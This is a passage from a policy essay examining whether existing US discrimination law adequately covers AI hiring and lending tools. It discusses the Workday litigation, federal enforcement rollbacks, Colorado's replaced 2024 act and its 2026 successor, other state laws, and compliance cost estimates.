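The Workday case could produce the first real ruling on whether hiring software has an unlawful disparate impact, but it is moving slowly. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. He sued in 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let an amended version proceed in July 2024, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes her reasoning that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

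The 2025 order let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have interpreted the statute as Workday does. An older applicant rejected by neutral software may therefore have a federal claim in California but not in Illinois or Florida.

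California law may also help people in other states. In June 2026 Lin let claims under that law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) warn in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California vendors may face such claims even when the applicant lives and applies elsewhere.

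The plaintiffs lost a dispute over Workday's bias-testing data the same month. Workday does not have to hand over the data because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs can still commission their own analysis, but a company that tests its software under its lawyers' supervision may be able to keep the results from rejected applicants.

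In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday produced contained no age information. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

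That last comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs but doesn't settle much, because people who apply for hundreds of jobs will be rejected by every kind of employer. A proper test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the feature on and off, and nobody can run it without the applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. The law didn't cause all of the delay, since Lin said in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel".

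### Coverage and deterrence

These cases support the narrow version of Thierer's claim. Government lawyers and private plaintiffs have used old statutes against an advertising platform, an employer, a lender and two software vendors. The vendors argued that their customers made the decisions, but in both cases a judge let the claims go ahead.

The cases are much weaker evidence that existing law deters discrimination. Workday alone supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations, so a handful of lawsuits covers a tiny share of automated decisions. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because they tended to start where the problem was unusually visible. iTutorGroup's rule depended on the birth date entered on an application, which an applicant could change, and Louis received a letter naming the score that led to her rejection. Applicants get no such clue when a model slightly lowers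 the scores of thousands of people.

Some companies probably watch these cases and quietly fix their software, as a defender of existing law could argue. Meta's decision to extend its system suggests this. But we can't tell from settlements how common it is. Finding out would require testing a sample of lending or hiring models, including those of firms that nobody has sued.

### The federal retreat

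In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that relied on it, including cases under Title VII, ECOA and the FHA. He also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. In the order, he objected that the doctrine pushes employers and lenders to take account of race, an objection the Office of Legal Counsel later developed into its argument about Title VII.

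The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that, under an internal memo, the agency would close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of that month. The agency still pursues intentional discrimination, so a rule like iTutorGroup's could presumably lead to a federal lawsuit. An applicant rejected by a neutral model must still file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue under Title VII, but she can no longer expect the agency to investigate it.

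The housing department has reversed itself too. When it backed the SafeRent plaintiffs in January 2023, its general counsel said that screening firms must avoid an "unjustified disparate impact", according to the Justice Department. Three years later the department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in July 2025 that its examiners would stop looking for disparate impact. Examiners can find a skewed model without waiting for a complaint, so this change may matter more to the woman with the mortgage than the loss of a few lawsuits.

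The CFPB went furthest, publishing its rule denying that ECOA authorises disparate-impact claims on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21. The bureau finds that ECOA lacks effects-based language, which both the FHA and Title VII contain. The FHA makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court has read that phrase as referring to effects.

The rule's opponents, such as NCLC, reply that Congress left the effects test alone whenever it amended ECOA. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about the FHA in 2015, but it could also point to exemptions Congress had added in 1988, which made little sense unless the statute already covered unintended effects. The opponents have no equally specific evidence for ECOA, so their case is respectable but probably not the stronger one.

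A court could consider the question in a direct challenge to the rule, or when a borrower sues a lender. The borrower has five years to sue under ECOA, so a loan decision made today could reach court under a different administration. But ECOA protects a lender that acted in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will surely invoke that protection, so the rule may weaken private lawsuits over current lending even if it is wrong.

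### Who can still sue

The executive order did not repeal any statute. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, pointed out soon afterwards that the order does not affect private litigation such as the Workday case, and suggested that state agencies might bring more disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims under Title VII and the FHA, and some can also use state law. States can enforce their own statutes, as Massachusetts did against Earnest about three months after the order.

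Of the five cases, the iTutorGroup case and the part of the Meta case about intentional discrimination would still fit federal priorities. The SafeRent plaintiffs could still sue, but probably without the Justice Department's support. Private plaintiffs must also find lawyers who will wait years for payment, and they cannot demand a company's records before suing, as an agency often can. Borrowers in states whose credit laws do not clearly cover unintended discriminatory effects are probably the most exposed.

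Critics of Thierer, including in the Tech Policy Press essay, see the retreat as a reason not to rely on existing law, because a president has shown how quickly federal agencies can stop enforcing it. The retreat can instead be read as a reason to restore enforcement, because a federal AI discrimination law would need the same agencies to enforce it. An administration that will not bring disparate-impact cases under Title VII is unlikely to bring them under a new statute.

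The second reading is persuasive about new federal law, unless Congress gave individuals strong rights to sue, but less so about the states, which can enforce new laws without federal help. Anyone who adopts it must also want disparate-impact enforcement back. Another president could revoke the executive order in a day, although the CFPB would need a new rulemaking to restore the effects test. Thierer did not ask Congress to restore disparate-impact enforcement when he testified in May 2025, a few weeks after Trump signed the order.

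## What would a law written for AI add?

Colorado is the best test of Thierer's view that AI doesn't need its own discrimination law. The state passed such a law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with an act much closer to what he wants. Nobody has enforced either act, so they can be compared only by what they require.

### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205 covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to adopt a written risk-management policy and complete an impact assessment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the assessment had to cover the system's intended uses, foreseeable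 risks of discrimination, data and known limitations, and how the deployer would monitor it.

Colorado's law would have required the bank to tell the woman with the mortgage about the software before the decision and to explain the decision afterwards. A firm would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general after discovering that its system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination. The penalty would have been $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

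Federal discrimination law requires little of this apart from the explanation. ECOA, for example, doesn't make lenders look for disparities before anyone complains. A researcher writing for the University of Denver describes the 2024 act's aim as preventive protection. In the Earnest case, an assessment before launch might have exposed the effect of using a college's default rate in the model. If the problem had emerged later, an official would have learned from the 90-day report about an effect that no rejected applicant could see.

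The act had weaknesses even by its supporters' standards. Companies assessed themselves, and Arnold & Porter's list of the assessments' contents includes no numerical limit on disparity like the ones Meta accepted. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* also describes strong safe harbours, including a rebuttable presumption that a firm had used reasonable care if it had followed the required steps. A bank could have completed all the paperwork and still used a skewed model.

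### R Street's objections

In 2025, R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* argued that the state had made policy in the wrong order, and that lawmakers should let firms introduce their products, study any resulting harm, and only then consider new rules. It isn't certain that Thierer wrote this post, but he did write a Reason magazine article on the same theme, *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, which also presents the act as rushed and lawmakers as struggling to repair it.

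The post makes a more modest claim about existing law than Thierer does. It says civil rights and consumer protection laws address "many of the hypothetical risks", whereas he told Texas lawmakers that discrimination was already flatly illegal. The post also objects that policing algorithms in advance treats firms as guilty until proven innocent. That objection is hard to reconcile with the presumption that firms that complied had used reasonable care.

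It also objects that bias is inherent in systems trained to produce the most probable next word, so a ban may not be technically feasible. This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, but a mortgage model usually predicts whether a borrower will default. A lender can compare several such models for accuracy and disparities between groups, much as the employer could in the hiring example.

The post is more persuasive when it argues that the act is vague. Governor Jared Polis signed the act while warning of a "complex compliance regime", and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, said it needed fixing. A small developer can infer very little from a duty of reasonable care about how much testing is enough. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* cites a letter from small AI developers who expected the burden to be untenable,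 especially for startups.

But the try-first approach needs someone to study the harm, and R Street doesn't explain who would. Applicants can't study it themselves, and companies have little reason to publish unflattering results. The impact assessments that R Street opposed would have produced some of the evidence it wanted lawmakers to wait for.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis convened a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The result, Senate Bill 26-189, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

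| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management policy and impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Required | Required |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
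| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review | On appeal | Where commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces these duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a bank can give the first notice through a prominent link on its website. If it turns the woman down, it must tell her what part the software played and how to find out what kinds of personal data the software used. She can have a wrong income figure corrected, but the right doesn't cover "opinions, predictions, scores". She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to overturn the decision and must look at the evidence rather than default to the software's output. The bank can combine all this with the adverse-action notice it must already send her under ECOA.

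These rights help most when the software uses an incorrect fact. But the software could use only correct facts and still weight them in a way that disadvantages Black applicants. Someone who reviews only the woman's file may see nothing odd, and the act doesn't entitle her to know how the bank treated white applicants. The impact assessment was the most likely source of that comparison, and the legislature removed it.

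On discrimination, the act does roughly what Thierer recommends. It makes developers and deployers answerable under existing state anti-discrimination law, and using automation does not excuse anyone. Like Thierer's own writing, the act leaves open whether unintended effects count as discrimination. Under the act, that depends on the state's other statutes. The act also covers more than AI, including most technology that uses computation on personal data to influence a consequential decision. A fixed rule like iTutorGroup's would probably be covered, so the act comes fairly close to the technology-neutral rules that Thierer says states may pass.

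The notice and review duties are harder to reconcile with Thierer's position because they apply whether or not anyone has discriminated. They add the least for mortgage applicants, who already have a federal right to know why they were denied, and the most for job applicants, who usually aren't given a reason.

The provisions on fault also go beyond restating the law. A court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only if its customer used the product as intended, marketed or agreed. Neither side can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discriminatory acts. The Workday case has partly been about whether federal law covers a vendor at all, and Colorado has now told its courts that state law can. Thierer could correctly reply that judges were already moving toward holding vendors liable in the Workday and SafeRent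 cases, but a small employer choosing software would rather not wait for a ruling.

Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and until 2030 he must usually give firms 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The woman can still bring her own discrimination claim under older law, but if the bank ignores her request for a review, she must rely on the attorney general to act.

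The rules that fill in the details were late. The attorney general proposed them in August 2026, revised them on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least another year. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the starting date.

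### Texas and Connecticut

Texas went further in Thierer's direction. Its 2025 act, the final version of the bill he attacked, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Existing law already banned intentional discrimination by lenders and employers, so the act mainly gives the state attorney general another way to pursue it, including against developers. The act does not help an applicant rejected by a neutral model, though she keeps any disparate-impact claim she had under other statutes. If Thierer is right that existing law suffices, the act is nearly redundant, which helps explain why he still thought it excessive.

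Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Connecticut's governor signed the state's act on June 2, 2026, and that its first provisions took effect on October 1. Under the act, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated system. That mostly confirms what Thierer and the federal agencies had long said about existing law. But Arnold & Porter report that the act also lets courts treat an employer's anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor.

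This gives companies a reason to test even if *Ricci* has made them wary of it, without requiring every company to do an assessment. An employer that wants credit for testing would presumably have to show the court what it did, which would make it harder to withhold the results under attorney-client privilege, as Workday has done. The strength of the incentive depends on how much credit judges give, and none has had time to rule on it.

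### The federal response

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over the 2024 act on April 9, 2026, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the act denied people equal protection by making developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics". Barnes & Thornburg connect the move to a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

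On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on the merits. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI had 28 days after final rules or a replacement law to file a new motion or an amended complaint, if necessary. It is unclear whether xAI has done so. Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted in May that the plaintiffs might extend the case to the new act, but there appears to have been no ruling on the constitutional questions by early December.

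The replacement leaves both plaintiffs with a harder case because it removes their main target, a special duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If they now argue that liability under Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law forces developers to discriminate, the same argument would threaten that law when a human makes the decision. The free speech claim is also weaker for a credit score than for a chatbot, because few people would regard a credit score as an opinion the bank wants to express.

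In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may deceive consumers, and so break federal law, if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The FTC gives Colorado's revised act as an example of such a law. A company may avoid the problem by truthfully stating what its model is designed to do. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC also thinks federal law may override Colorado's act, and it objects in particular to the act's liability provisions.

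Those provisions apply existing state discrimination law, so Thierer should prefer them to the rest of the act. If they put improper pressure on developers, so does the law they apply. The FTC also seems to assume that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. That is sometimes true, but reducing bias can also make a system more accurate. Correcting the bias in Optum's tool, for example, would have made it better at finding people who needed care.

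The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, urges the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats attempts to remove bias as deception. Even the libertarian Cato Institute, which shares the concern about state laws and free speech, asked the FTC to be restrained about its own authority. The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement apparently remains a proposal. A final version would still only express the agency's view, and a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

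### What compliance costs

Thierer's most specific evidence on cost is a European Commission estimate, which he gives as $193,000 to $330,000 upfront and $71,400 a year. The estimate comes from a 2021 study that the Commission ordered while preparing the EU's AI Act, and the original figures are in euros. It covers what a company without a quality management system would spend to set one up and maintain it. Such a system consists of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the company's products. The study gave a separate estimate for the cost of assessing each AI system.

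The figure does not apply well to American law. In Europe the duty falls on the provider of a high-risk system, roughly what Colorado calls a developer. Colorado's 2024 act placed the nearest equivalent, a risk-management policy, on deployers. The 2026 act requires neither, and nor do the Texas and Connecticut acts. A bank that already has procedures for checking its models would also pay much less than one that has none.

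The estimate does show why fixed costs worry small firms. At the top of the range, five years would cost 330,000 + 5 × 71,400 = €687,000. That is about €1.40 per application for a lender that handles 100,000 a year, and about €275 for one that handles 500. Colorado's 2024 act partly addressed this by exempting many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the policy and the assessment, but it gave small developers no such exemption.

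Estimates for Colorado are no better. In a 2026 opinion article in The Colorado Sun, startup founder Kyle Shannon warns that the 2024 act put $5.5 billion of the state's output and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030, but he doesn't name the source of these figures or explain the method. Crenshaw fairly criticizes the state for publishing no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost. That leaves no usable number on either side of Thierer's claim that such rules cost more than they prevent.

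The claim that complying with many different state laws is costly is easier to believe. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) argue that a business operating nationwide is in effect bound by the most restrictive state's law. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan shows that the two differ substantially. California's apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's can apply when it merely assists. California also exempts smaller businesses, unlike Colorado. A lender in both states has to work out which notices each of its tools requires. This is a good argument for one federal standard, but not for or against including assessments in it.

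### Proposals for a federal law

The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, would ban algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, require independent evaluation before and after deployment, and let individuals sue. Congress hasn't passed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, has pressed for similar scrutiny in housing and lending. Its 2022 framework would have auditors examine what a model is for, how its developers built it, and how it performs in use.

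Supporters of the bill can point to gaps in existing law. The bill would cover health care and, for algorithms, settle the question about lending that the CFPB's new rule has reopened. The right to sue matters even more now that the federal government has pulled back. An outside evaluator is also more likely than the bank to report that the bank's model is skewed.

Independent evaluation would cost more than the self-assessments Colorado abandoned, and supporters of independent evaluation have no better estimate of the benefits than Thierer has of the costs. Thierer could also answer that any new ban on disparate impact should cover human decisions too. He hasn't proposed this, but it would fit his preference for technology-neutral law. He would find the evaluations harder to accept, because they are most useful before the software has rejected anyone.
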